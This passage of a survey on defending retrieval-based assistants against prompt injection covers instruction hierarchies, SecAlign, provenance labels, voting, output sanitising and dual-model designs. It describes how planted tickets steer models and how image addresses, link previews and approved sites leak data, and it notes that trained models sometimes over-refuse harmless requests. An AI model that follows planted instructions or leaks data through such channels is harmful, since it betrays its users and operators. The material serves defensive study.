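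Hines and colleagues compared prompt injection to a flaw in old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation. Moving the tones to a different frequency prevented accidental interference, but people could still make free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Telephone companies fixed this by sending control signals over a separate channel. Spotlighting resembles the change of frequency, and its inventors accept that it is not secure against deliberate interference.

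### Training a model to rank its sources

Marks work better if developers train the model to respect them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI trained a model to give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then text from tools and websites.

The model should still follow a low-ranking instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranking ones, such as a user's request that a car sales assistant speak Spanish. To teach this, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool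 result as conflicting, and used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to write the examples.

They applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training improved by up to 34%. Explaining the ranking in a system message worked much less well than the training. General ability stayed about the same, and the main drawback was that the model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. A company that uses such a model pays nothing extra per question, because the training has already happened.

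A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), trains a model to rank instructions in five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it affects a higher level. It compares the rule that tool results must not override safety rules to Biba's ban on writing to a higher level. However, a program enforces the rule in Biba's model, while a language model is only trained to follow it.

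### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) aims for something closer to a parameterised query. The developer passes instructions and data as separate inputs, and an ordinary program joins them with separators reserved in the model's vocabulary. Before joining them, the program deletes any copies of those separators from the data, repeating until nothing changes in case removing one copy creates another. The stranger therefore can't write a genuine separator into a ticket, and no model has to judge the ticket to prevent it. The filter also deletes double hash marks, which many technical documents use for headings, so it can slightly damage legitimate text.

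The program makes the boundary between instructions and data impossible to forge, but the model still has to ignore instructions that appear in the data. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary requests, half of which they left unchanged. In the other half, they inserted a second instruction into the data, if there was any, and trained the models to ignore it. Half of these insertions also included a fake answer, to imitate attackers who pretend that the first task is finished.

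Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended Llama and Mistral models, and at most 2% of the time with StruQ. The strongest attacks that a computer had optimised against each model still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral with StruQ, compared with 97% and 99% without it. Quality scores barely changed with StruQ, going from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

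Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced the remaining weakness to the training goal. StruQ rewards the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V*^*L* different answers of length *L*, so making one good answer likelier does little to make one particular bad answer less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on three items at once: an input *x* that contains an injection, the answer *y*_w to the real instruction, and the answer *y*_l to the injected one. For each of them it minimises

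−log σ( β log [π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad answer less likely, than in the original model. Comparing both with the frozen copy keeps the model from drifting too far from its old behaviour.

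The injected instruction comes from another example in the same collection, which already contains its answer, so nobody has to write the bad answers. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest attack tested succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. SecAlign did not reduce the quality of either model's answers, and its training changes less than 0.5% of the model's weights. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which describes an improved recipe, reports no added computation when the defended model runs.

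In most of these tests, the attacker tried to make the model print one fixed phrase. That makes success easy to count, but a paragraph that nudges an employee towards the wrong link would be harder to detect and may work differently. StruQ and SecAlign also require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can mark its prompt but has to rely on whatever training the vendor has done.

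### Labels that reach into the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that StruQ and SecAlign still leave the model to learn from examples which text to distrust. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers build the source of each token into the model's calculations. The application assigns every token a number, called a ring, which is 0 for the operator's text, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's text and any data the operator trusts, and 3 for untrusted external text. The application passes this number alongside the text, so no wording in a ticket can change it.

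The model uses the ring in two places. It first adds a learned vector for the ring to the vector of each token, much as ASIDE, described earlier, rotates the vectors of data. Rings also affect attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. A model normally scores how relevant token *j* is to token *i* from their content alone. The new design adds a term that depends only on their rings:

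a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

The first term is the usual score, where q_i represents the kind of information relevant to token *i*, k_j represents the kind token *j* contains, and *d* is the length of these vectors. B is a four-by-four table of learned numbers, one for each pair of rings. Before the final training stage, the researchers set its entries to a large negative number wherever the user's or the model's own tokens attend to ring 3, and to zero everywhere else. The model then uses very little information from untrusted text, whatever that text contains.

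Training takes two stages. The first teaches a released model to work with the new parts, using about 105,000 ordinary examples. The second teaches it to ignore ring 3, using about 60,000 examples, of which 24,000 contain injections. On the four test sets in the table above, the attack success rate fell below 1% on Llama 3 8B. The rate on the same sets was 0% to 6.9% with SecAlign, and 0.3% to 8.6% with ordinary training on the same examples without the new parts. Most of the protection comes from the attention table. Setting it to zero in the finished Llama model raised the attack success rate on the mixed tasks to 72%.

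Zhang and colleagues measured quality by having another model compare the new design's answers with the original model's, where 50% means no change. The new design scored 48.8% on Llama, 60.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 42.7% on Mistral 7B. Skipping the first training stage lowered all three scores below 30%.

This design is hard to apply to the kettle ticket. In the second training stage and the mixed-task test, the researchers put only the planted instruction in ring 3 and left the document around it in ring 2. A real system cannot do this without first finding the instruction, so it would have to put the whole ticket in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then suppresses honest text along with the injection, so an employee who asks about leaks might get an answer that overlooks the customer's complaint. Their quality test used 805 general prompts, so it does not show how well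 the model answers from documents in ring 3. The loss of honest text is the most important drawback for a RAG system, and until someone measures it, the near-zero attack rates are weak evidence that the design would suit a support assistant.

### Should a document outrank the user?

All these methods need an order of authority, and designers disagree about what it should be. OpenAI's hierarchy ranks third-party text last, and a sample system message in Wallace and colleagues' paper lists "uploaded and retrieved documents" in the lowest group, below the user. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) ranks the operator first, retrieved text second and the user last. Its program tags each part of the prompt with its source, and the system message tells the model to refuse any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked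 one. The tagging needs no training. It was part of a defence, along with screening of questions and answers, that cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% in the paper's tests.

Each order protects a different party. Ahmed and colleagues had in mind a public chatbot, whose user may be the attacker. If a customer insists that the kettle has a ten-year warranty, the chatbot should follow the manual. OpenAI's order protects the user from people who write documents. In the support assistant, the employee asks an honest question and the stranger writes the ticket, so ranking the ticket above the employee would give the stranger authority over the employee. Ahmed and colleagues' threat model allows attackers to add text to the knowledge base through reviews and support tickets, which makes their ranking hard to defend for those sources.

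Much of the dispute disappears if designers separate the power to give orders from the power to supply facts. Ahmed and colleagues partly do this by letting retrieved text supply facts but not set the chatbot's role or policy. A fuller version for the kettle company might look like this.

| Text | Its instructions | Its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Company's rules | Binding | Settle company policy |
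| Employee's question | Followed within the rules | Describe what the employee needs |
| Product manual | Passed on as advice, never carried out | Settle facts about the product |
| Customer ticket | Never carried out | Show only what the customer wrote |

Neither published order can express this table, because each puts all retrieved text at one level. The manual and the ticket differ in who may write them, so the program needs the provenance records from the previous section to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents.

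A developer sets each text's priority by choosing where to place it in the prompt. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to put the task in the system message and third-party text in the user message, instead of combining them in one message. That suits a program that only summarises documents, where no user gives instructions. In the support assistant, the user message already holds the employee's instructions, so the ticket belongs in the tool output, which Wallace and colleagues rank last in priority.

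Putting text in the wrong part of the prompt has become more dangerous. Models are deliberately trained to rank the system message above other text, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that they now also learn this ranking from ordinary chat records, in which the model almost always obeys the system message. A developer who pastes retrieved chunks into the system message therefore gives any stranger's ticket among them the company's authority.

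### Scanning chunks before they enter the prompt

Prompt assembly is also the last chance to leave a chunk out. Ahmed and colleagues check each retrieved chunk against a list of patterns typical of attacks, such as phrases that tell the model to drop its instructions. They remove a matching chunk or keep it with a warning tag. The check is deterministic, but an attacker can often avoid the patterns by rephrasing. Their whole framework, which includes other checks, added a median of 61 milliseconds per request.

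Pattern lists also fail in the other direction, because the same sentence can be harmless in one document and an attack in another. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, gives the example of a line about deleting all previous output, which belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news article. A scanner that reads only the chunk cannot always tell the two cases apart. Rai therefore trained a small model, with about half a billion parameters, to read the user's question and the retrieved text together and label the pair as safe, suspicious or malicious.

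A larger model wrote 5,233 examples, and a second model from a different family agreed with 95% of the labels. On examples held back from training, the small model caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless cases. A pattern-based filter caught 68.8% of attacks. Meta's Prompt-Guard detector caught 90%, but it also flagged 69% of harmless cases because it reacted to ordinary instructions.

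Rai also built pairs in which an identical sentence was harmless in one setting and malicious in the other. The small model judged both halves correctly in 75% of pairs, and the pattern filter did so in 17.5%. This is the more relevant result for a support desk whose manuals are full of commands. All the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so results on real tickets might be worse.

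The scan takes 293 to 404 milliseconds for a single request, well above Rai's target of 100. A company can't do this work in advance, because the model needs the question as input. When Rai tried the scanner on a public collection of knowledge poisoning attacks, it caught almost none, so it would probably miss the false five-year warranty too.

### Separate calls and a vote

A planted chunk can also interfere with the chunks next to it, because the model reads them all at once. The system can prevent this by sending each chunk to the model in a separate call, with the same question, and then combining the answers. The stranger's ticket can then corrupt only the call that contains it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, and they call their system RobustRAG.

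Suppose an employee asks whether the kettle's warranty lasts two years or five, and the search returns five chunks. Four are from genuine documents that say two years, and the fifth is the ticket with the false figure. If all five go into a single prompt, text in the ticket could make the model ignore the other four. If the model instead reads each chunk in a separate call, it answers "two" four times and "five" once, and an ordinary program counts the votes and returns "two". The ticket can affect only one vote, however it is worded.

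If the stranger files three tickets and all three are retrieved, they push out two of the genuine chunks. The vote is then three to two for "five", and the system returns the false figure even though isolation worked as intended. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a limit on any defence that works only from the retrieved text, since a person who read the same five chunks would also have no sound basis for choosing "two".

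The method can identify safe answers in advance. Let *k* be the number of retrieved chunks and *k′* the most that the attacker can plant. Planted chunks push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, so *k* − *k′* genuine chunks always remain. If the leading answer among those is ahead of the runner-up by more than *k′* votes, nothing the attacker writes can change the result.

If all five chunks say "two" and a planted ticket replaces one of them, the correct answer keeps four votes and the attacker can gain at most one. With two planted tickets, the correct answer still wins by three votes to two. With three, it can lose by three votes to two, so the guarantee fails. The guarantee also weakens when genuine chunks don't mention the warranty, because a call that answers "I don't know" casts no vote. If only one of the four remaining genuine chunks gives the figure, a single planted ticket can force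 a tie.

For most questions, which have no fixed list of answers, RobustRAG collects the distinct keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough of them, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords without the documents. Another version combines the calls as they generate text. At each step, it adds up the probabilities the calls give each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. If that token's lead is too small, it can use the token the model would choose without any documents. Each call can add at most 1 to a token's total, which limits the effect of a planted chunk. This version needs access to the model's token probabilities.

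Xiang and colleagues ran tests on samples of 100 questions, with one planted chunk among the ten retrieved. On multiple-choice questions, the two small models they tried were guaranteed to answer 69% and 71% correctly, whatever the planted chunk contained. On questions with short free answers, the guaranteed share was between 26% and 38%. Actual attacks, using injected instructions or planted false statements, succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% against the undefended system. With five of the ten chunks planted, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

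RobustRAG barely changed accuracy on short questions, apart from a 7-point drop in one case. It reduced quality more on short biographies, where one model's score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keywords and to 71.2 with combined probabilities. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Ten calls don't take ten times as long because each reads only one chunk, but the system has to process its instructions and examples ten times. *PRA-RAG* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026) also aim for provable robustness against planted documents.

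Voting is the only method in this section that protects against false statements as well as injected instructions, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It does depend on how votes are counted. Because tickets are free to file, the kettle company should give one vote to each independent source instead of each chunk, and perhaps count all tickets from the public form as one source.

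Voting also needs several documents that answer the same question. It works for the warranty, which appears in the manual, the wiki and the price list. It can fail when the question is whether other customers have reported leaks, because each ticket describes a separate event and a majority vote could discard the report from the one customer who noticed the fault first. To answer that question, the model has to read tickets written by strangers and rely on at least some of what they contain.

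## The case for checking the answer before it is shown or used

Advocates of output validation assume that an assistant that has to read strangers' tickets, and partly rely on them, will sometimes follow instructions planted in one. Even if those instructions dictate every word of the answer, the model still only produces text. That text can do harm only by making a browser fetch something, making a program do something, or persuading a person. Browsers and programs follow fixed rules, so ordinary code can limit what they do with the text without determining whether an attack took place.

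Microsoft says it does not count on blocking every injection against its own assistants, and tries to design its systems so that a successful injection still causes no security breach. It compares this with the protections in operating systems that stop many memory errors from becoming break-ins.

Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep trying. If each ticket has an independent 1% chance of working, a stranger who files 100 tickets has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Willison also says that data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send the data out, all at once. The last is generally the easiest to remove. The kettle company's support assistant needs tickets and order records, but it doesn't need to contact unknown servers.

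### Images and links that carry data out

Most chat windows render Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to turn text into headings, links and images. When an answer contains an image, the employee's browser requests the file from the server named in the image's address. The address can include extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read the whole address in its log. A model under the stranger's control could write an image address that points to the stranger's server and ends with a customer's phone number. The browser would send the number as soon as the answer appeared, without a click, and the image could be a single grey pixel.

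NVIDIA's team notes that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published on this problem in mid-2023, and that it still finds the flaw in products.

A link leaks data in the same way when somebody clicks on it, and its label can hide the address. In Slack and Discord, a link can leak data without a click, because they fetch the page behind it to show its title and a preview picture, as Willison noted in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024). If the kettle company moved its assistant into Slack, a plain link could leak data as quickly as an image. Slack lets developers switch off previews for an app's messages, and the company should do so.

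### NVIDIA's four remedies

NVIDIA's team starts with a content security policy, a set of rules that the web server sends to the browser with a page. The policy can list the sites from which images may come, and the browser then refuses to load images from anywhere else. This control is deterministic, and it barely restricts the kettle company's staff, because the only pictures they need are probably those in the manuals. However, developers have to turn it on. In *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, veganmosfet (2025) found that the chat page of Dify, a platform for building RAG assistants, applied no such policy to images by default.

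*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of an attack on a commercial assistant, recommends a policy that also blocks scripts, plug-ins, forms and embedded frames in model output. It suggests adding a signed media proxy, a server that loads images for the browser, but only from unexpired addresses with a valid signature. A model without the signing key cannot invent an address that the proxy will accept. Of the six defences the study compares, only the strict policy and the proxy stop the image from loading automatically.

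For links, NVIDIA's team suggests showing the full address before the browser opens it, or making links inactive so the reader has to copy and paste them. This depends on the reader noticing something wrong, but many legitimate addresses also end in a long string of random-looking characters. ChatGPT's approach is more helpful. When it detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. An employee who sees a customer's phone number in the warning can judge whether to send it.

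The team's next remedy is to sanitise the answer by removing Markdown, HTML, web addresses and anything else that a browser might act on. Google's Gemini does part of this. According to The Hacker News (2025), it removes external image addresses, and it also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as malicious. A check on a site's reputation will probably miss a server that an attacker set up yesterday, so removing the image addresses gives stronger protection.

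It is easy to sanitise an answer incompletely. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding assistants, reports that a diagram feature in one of them could also load images from outside. A filter that removed only Markdown images would have missed it. Timing also matters. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a flaw in which Microsoft's Copilot sanitised its answers only after it had finished writing them. The browser displayed the text as it arrived, so it had already loaded the image by then. Varonis concludes that sanitising must happen at the moment of display.

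The check must also happen everywhere the answer appears. In *OpenAI API Logs*, PromptArmor, a firm that tests AI products, describes an application that blocked a malicious answer. The data leaked anyway when a developer opened the blocked answer in OpenAI's log viewer, which rendered the answer's image.

NVIDIA's last resort is to disable active content and show plain text. This removes the leak through images and links in the chat window, but the employee loses the clickable sources that make RAG answers easy to check. The kettle company could keep those sources by letting the model cite documents only by number. An ordinary program would look up the number in the knowledge base and build the link, so the model would never write an address.

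### Weak points in a list of approved sites

A content security policy controls which sites the browser contacts, but not what those sites do with a request. In the Copilot case, the policy allowed Microsoft's Bing, and one of Bing's image tools would fetch a picture from any address it received. The browser sent the stolen text to Bing, which passed it on to the attacker's server. The policy did not apply to that second request because it went from one server to another.

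An approved site may also store what strangers send to it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email program whose policy allowed requests to Google Docs, where anyone can create a form. An image request submitted the victim's emails to the attacker's form. In a similar case from Willison's *Hacking Google Bard*, Google's policy allowed only its own domains, but outsiders could run small programs on one of them. An approved domain can also change owners. Salesforce left an expired domain on its list, and researchers registered it.

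For each site on its list, the kettle company should ask whether a stranger could get the site to store or forward a request. This is probably possible on a large platform with thousands of features, but not on a server that holds only the company's product pictures.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two further objections to lists of trusted sites. A link can start on a trusted site and redirect elsewhere, so checking only the starting point is not enough. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A separate crawler, with no access to conversations, records addresses that are already public. ChatGPT may load those automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the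 system tells the model to try a different site or asks the user before loading it.

A small leak remains because the choice of which public address to load can convey information. If an attacker assigns a public page to each of the 36 letters and digits, each page the model loads reveals one character. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests limiting this by preventing the model from loading the same address twice in one session. Rehberger also warned that some teams at OpenAI might not adopt the safeguard. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported an image leak in another OpenAI product (*Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*). OpenAI has since fixed it.

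Checking the displayed answer misses data that leaves by another route. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise a web page whose hidden description contained instructions. The agent, which ran on a small model, sent private data to an outside server in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the summary looked harmless. Splitting the data across several requests also got past simple scanners that look for secrets. Limiting the sites the agent could contact worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. The kettle company's list should therefore cover requests from its own servers as well as from employees' browsers.

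### Schemas, fixed lists and ranges

When the assistant asks for a refund, its output goes to a payment program, which needs only a few facts. Developers can describe those facts in a schema, a definition of the fields that a request must contain and the values that each may take. The kettle company's schema for refunds might look like this:

```
order_id    eight digits
category    one of: faulty, late, wrong_item
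amount      a number from 0.01 to 80.00
(no other fields allowed)
```

The system can enforce the schema while the model is writing. The writing tutor in *Prober.ai* (2026) uses an OpenAI feature that restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema. A program can also check the finished request. The validator in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) rejects output that has an extra field, a missing field or a value of the wrong type, and then scans the rest for script-like content. The phishing-page detector in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) repairs small formatting errors and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation. For payments, it is safer to reject every malformed request, because a program that repairs one has to guess what was intended.

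The table shows how the refund schema would handle five requests that the stranger's ticket might cause.

| Request written by the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund of 5,000 | Stopped, because the amount is out of range |
| Category "manager's promise" | Stopped, because it is not on the list |
| Extra field containing another customer's address | Stopped, because the schema has no such field |
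| Order number that matches no order | Passes the schema, but a search of the order database would stop it |
| Refund of 45 on the stranger's own order, marked "faulty" | Passes |

The request in the last row is identical to one an honest employee might want. The category is permitted, the amount is plausible and the order exists, but the model chose "faulty" because of an instruction in a ticket. No check on the request alone can detect this, so the system needs either a rule that takes account of what the model has read or a person's approval. The limit of 80 caps the loss on each refund but not the number of refunds, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

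A schema protects the payment program only if that program acts on exactly what the validator approved. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026), strict validation stopped nothing in tests where a second program read the original text again, because the two programs could interpret it differently. A safer design builds a new request from the approved fields and discards the original.

The model can also be made to choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing free text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests an assistant that reads security logs that attackers can write to. In its most restricted version, the model can only call an event benign, suspicious or malicious, or pick one of three pre-written recommendations. An answer with three possible values can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which is too little to hold a customer record. An attacker can still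 try to make the model choose "benign". The support assistant could answer the question about leaks with a count of complaints and a list of tickets, but an employee who wants to know why the seal fails needs an explanation in sentences.

### Output that another program might run

Text that is harmless in one program can be a command in another. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists web browsers, database engines and system interpreters among the programs that may execute a model's output. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* to treat the model like any other user and to check whatever it sends to other programs.

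The application also needs to encode the model's output for the program that receives it. In a web page, the character `<` can begin an HTML tag. If the application replaces it with `&lt;`, the browser displays `<` without treating it as markup. For a database, the application should pass the model's text as a value in a parameterised query. This works for names and order numbers, but not when the model writes the whole query, because an attacker may have chosen the query's structure.

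Some applications run code that the model has written. NVIDIA's team counts this among the most serious flaws it regularly finds. Developers often begin by letting the model write code for charts, then extend this to calculations, database queries and data analysis. An attacker who controls the model can run commands inside the application and may reach everything the application can. The team found that checks around the code were not enough, because attackers can hide a command under several layers of obfuscation.

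It recommends limiting the model's output to a choice from a set of permitted functions. If an employee asks for last month's average refund, the model would return the month and the name of a function that calculates averages, and a program that the developers wrote would do the calculation. Employees could no longer ask for calculations that nobody had anticipated. If they need that freedom, the team says, the code that the model writes should run in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the system. The sandbox contains the damage, but the code could still calculate the wrong average.

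### Checks on what the answer means

Format rules can't show whether the company would want to give an answer. To check this, many systems add classifiers or compare the answer with reference texts. Ahmed and colleagues built an output layer with five rules and a separate test for "drift", meaning that the chatbot no longer sounds like itself. Several of these checks compare texts by their vectors.

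| Check on the answer | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the operator's system prompt | 0.85 or more | Block and log |
| Words associated with known attempts to change the model's role | A match | Block and log |
| Phrases in which the model acknowledges new instructions | A match | Block |
| Harmful content, scored by the classifier Llama Guard 2 | 0.5 or more | Block and log |
| Warning passed on from the screening of the user's question | Warning present | Send to a person |
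| Distance from a sample answer in the chatbot's normal style | More than 0.40 | Send to a person |

On its own, this layer reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 38.6%, more than either of the framework's other two layers did alone. It took about 29 milliseconds per answer and wrongly blocked the answers to 6.7% of harmless questions. At a support desk that handles 500 questions a day, it would block about 33 good answers daily, and staff might soon start looking for ways around the filter.

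The evaluation also favoured the output layer. Ahmed and colleagues counted an answer as a data leak only if its similarity to the system prompt reached 0.85, and as manipulated only if Llama Guard 2 classified it as unsafe. The layer uses the same two checks to block answers, so its success on those measures was partly guaranteed. A human annotator's close agreement with the automatic scoring on 100 samples is somewhat reassuring.

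A larger problem for the kettle company is that the leak test checks only for the system prompt. Comparing answers with the prompt is a good way to catch a model repeating its instructions, but it won't detect a stolen phone number. None of the rules inspects links or images either, so an answer that leaks a customer's details through an image address could pass all six checks. This layer could therefore only supplement NVIDIA's remedies.

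Attacks can also succeed when the answer stays below a detection threshold. With all three layers of the framework running, 32 of 284 test attacks still succeeded, and in seven of those the answer drifted from the normal style by less than 0.40. Another five spread the attack over several turns of conversation, which the output layer can miss because it judges each answer separately.

Some systems ask a second language model to judge the answer. That model can be injected too, because an attacker who controls the first model can make it write text addressed to the second. Ahmed and colleagues mention the same weakness in an older defence that used a second model to paraphrase the user's input. Notes on a Google talk, *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, call using a model as judge a "recursive trap". If the judge can only output "allow" or "block", it can't leak anything itself, but it can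 still be deceived into allowing a bad answer. Adding a judge can still make the attack harder, because the attacker has to fool both models.

### Citations and grounding

A RAG system can also compare an answer with the documents it came from. A citation check tests whether each cited source was among the retrieved chunks, and perhaps whether a quotation appears there word for word. Ordinary code can do both. A grounding check tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, which normally requires a model. That model has to read the retrieved passages, so it is directly exposed to the stranger's ticket.

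Both checks work best against claims the model invents. If the assistant invents a ten-year warranty, no passage will support it. But if it repeats the false five-year warranty and cites the stranger's ticket, the answer is correctly cited and grounded, even though the ticket is false. Planted instructions are a little easier to catch, because a link they add to an answer about leaking kettles may have no support in any genuine source.

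Checking every sentence against its cited passages made the building-regulations assistant in Yingyan He's thesis refuse most questions. A narrower check might do better. The kettle company could require the assistant to return the warranty period as a separate field, along with the number of the document that supports it. A program would accept the figure only if the provenance record shows that the document is a product manual. It would then reject the false five-year warranty without any model having to judge it. Developers would have to write such a rule for every kind of fact that matters, and the rule would not help if someone had altered the manual.

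Many questions have no such field. Suppose the stranger wants to hide the leaks, and the ticket leads the assistant to tell the employee that no other customer has reported any. The answer contains no link, image or code, fits any schema that allows a sentence of text, and is polite, on topic and normal in style. It would pass every format check and all six checks in Ahmed and colleagues' output layer. A grounding check might flag it if the retrieved chunks included other complaints, but not if the planted text had pushed those complaints out of the search results.

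Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact on the user, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. Output validation can block much of this damage with ordinary code. The definition does not cover harm from false answers, such as when an employee believes one and tells customers that their kettle is the only one that leaks.

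## The case for limiting actions once untrusted text has been read

A refund of 45 on the stranger's own order passes every check on the request itself. The only sign of a problem is that the assistant asked for the refund after reading a ticket that told it to. Advocates of limiting actions want the payment program to take that history into account, so that the stranger gains nothing even if the model obeys the ticket.

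David C, writing for the NCSC, argues that an attacker who controls the model can use every tool it can call, so designers should plan for what would happen if the attacker held those tools directly. The NCSC therefore puts more weight on safeguards that constrain the system's actions without using a language model than on keeping malicious text away from the model. When a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party", according to a rule David C quotes from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not let random correspondents use its privileged tools, so a model reading their mail should not have those tools either.

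Suppose the kettle company's customers can file tickets and track their own orders, while only staff can issue refunds. Once the stranger's ticket is in the prompt, the assistant can't issue refunds. If the search also returned another customer's ticket, the assistant keeps only the permissions both customers share, so it can't look up either one's order. Ordinary code can enforce these limits however the ticket is worded, because it needs to know only which documents went into the prompt and who wrote them.

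Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply a similar principle to agents, which are models that can call tools. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six patterns that give up some generality. Four of them suit an assistant that searches documents.

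### Fixing the plan before the search

If the rule were applied strictly, the support assistant could do almost nothing after its first search. Most designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the component that decides what to do.

The simplest way to limit actions is to have the model choose them before it reads any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the ticket for a certain order and email a summary to the quality team. The model first lists the steps: search the tickets, then email the quality team. A program carries out only those steps, so a ticket that demands a refund cannot trigger one. The ticket can still distort the summary, because the model reads it while writing the email.

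For questions that span many documents, they suggest a map-reduce pattern, which uses separate model calls much as RobustRAG does. If the employee asks how many of this month's tickets report leaks, each call reads one ticket, has no tools and may answer only yes or no. An ordinary program then counts the answers. An instruction planted in one ticket can make the count wrong by at most one, as a false complaint could.

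### Two models and a program between them

The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, divides the work between two models. The privileged model receives the employee's request and can call tools, but never reads retrieved text. The quarantined model reads the ticket and has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes work between them.

When the search returns the ticket, the orchestrator stores it under a name such as `$TICKET` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$TICKET`, which the quarantined model writes and the orchestrator stores as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model then requests an email with `$SUMMARY` as its body, and the orchestrator inserts the text when it sends the message. If the ticket contains a demand for a refund, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot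 issue refunds.

The stranger can still manipulate the values themselves. If the employee wants a reply sent to the address given in the ticket, the quarantined model has to extract that address, and the stranger can influence which one it returns. The privileged model would pass it on without seeing it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this by tracking every value. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, a pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. For the summary request it might write:

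```
ticket  = search_tickets(order="20418833")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the complaint", ticket)
send_email(to="quality team", body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs this program. It gives each value a capability, a tag that records where the value came from and who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. Here `summary` carries the ticket's tag, while the recipient comes from the employee's request. The company's policy could allow sending ticket text to colleagues but block sending anything to an address taken from a ticket.

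Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts, where attackers have planted instructions in some of the material the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A support desk that adopted it would pay nearly three times as much for model use and would have to rebuild its assistant around the interpreter.

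### Labels checked at every action

CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what a search returns. If an employee says "look into the leaks and do what the manual recommends", nobody can plan the task without reading the manual. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible Microsoft design that lets the planning model read untrusted text when it has to, then restricts what the model can do afterwards.

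Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, which spreads as in Biba's low-water mark, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Only people who may read all the sources of a text may read the text. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies the company's policy. A typical policy permits a consequential action, such as a refund, only if the request came from a trusted context. It permits sending a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it.

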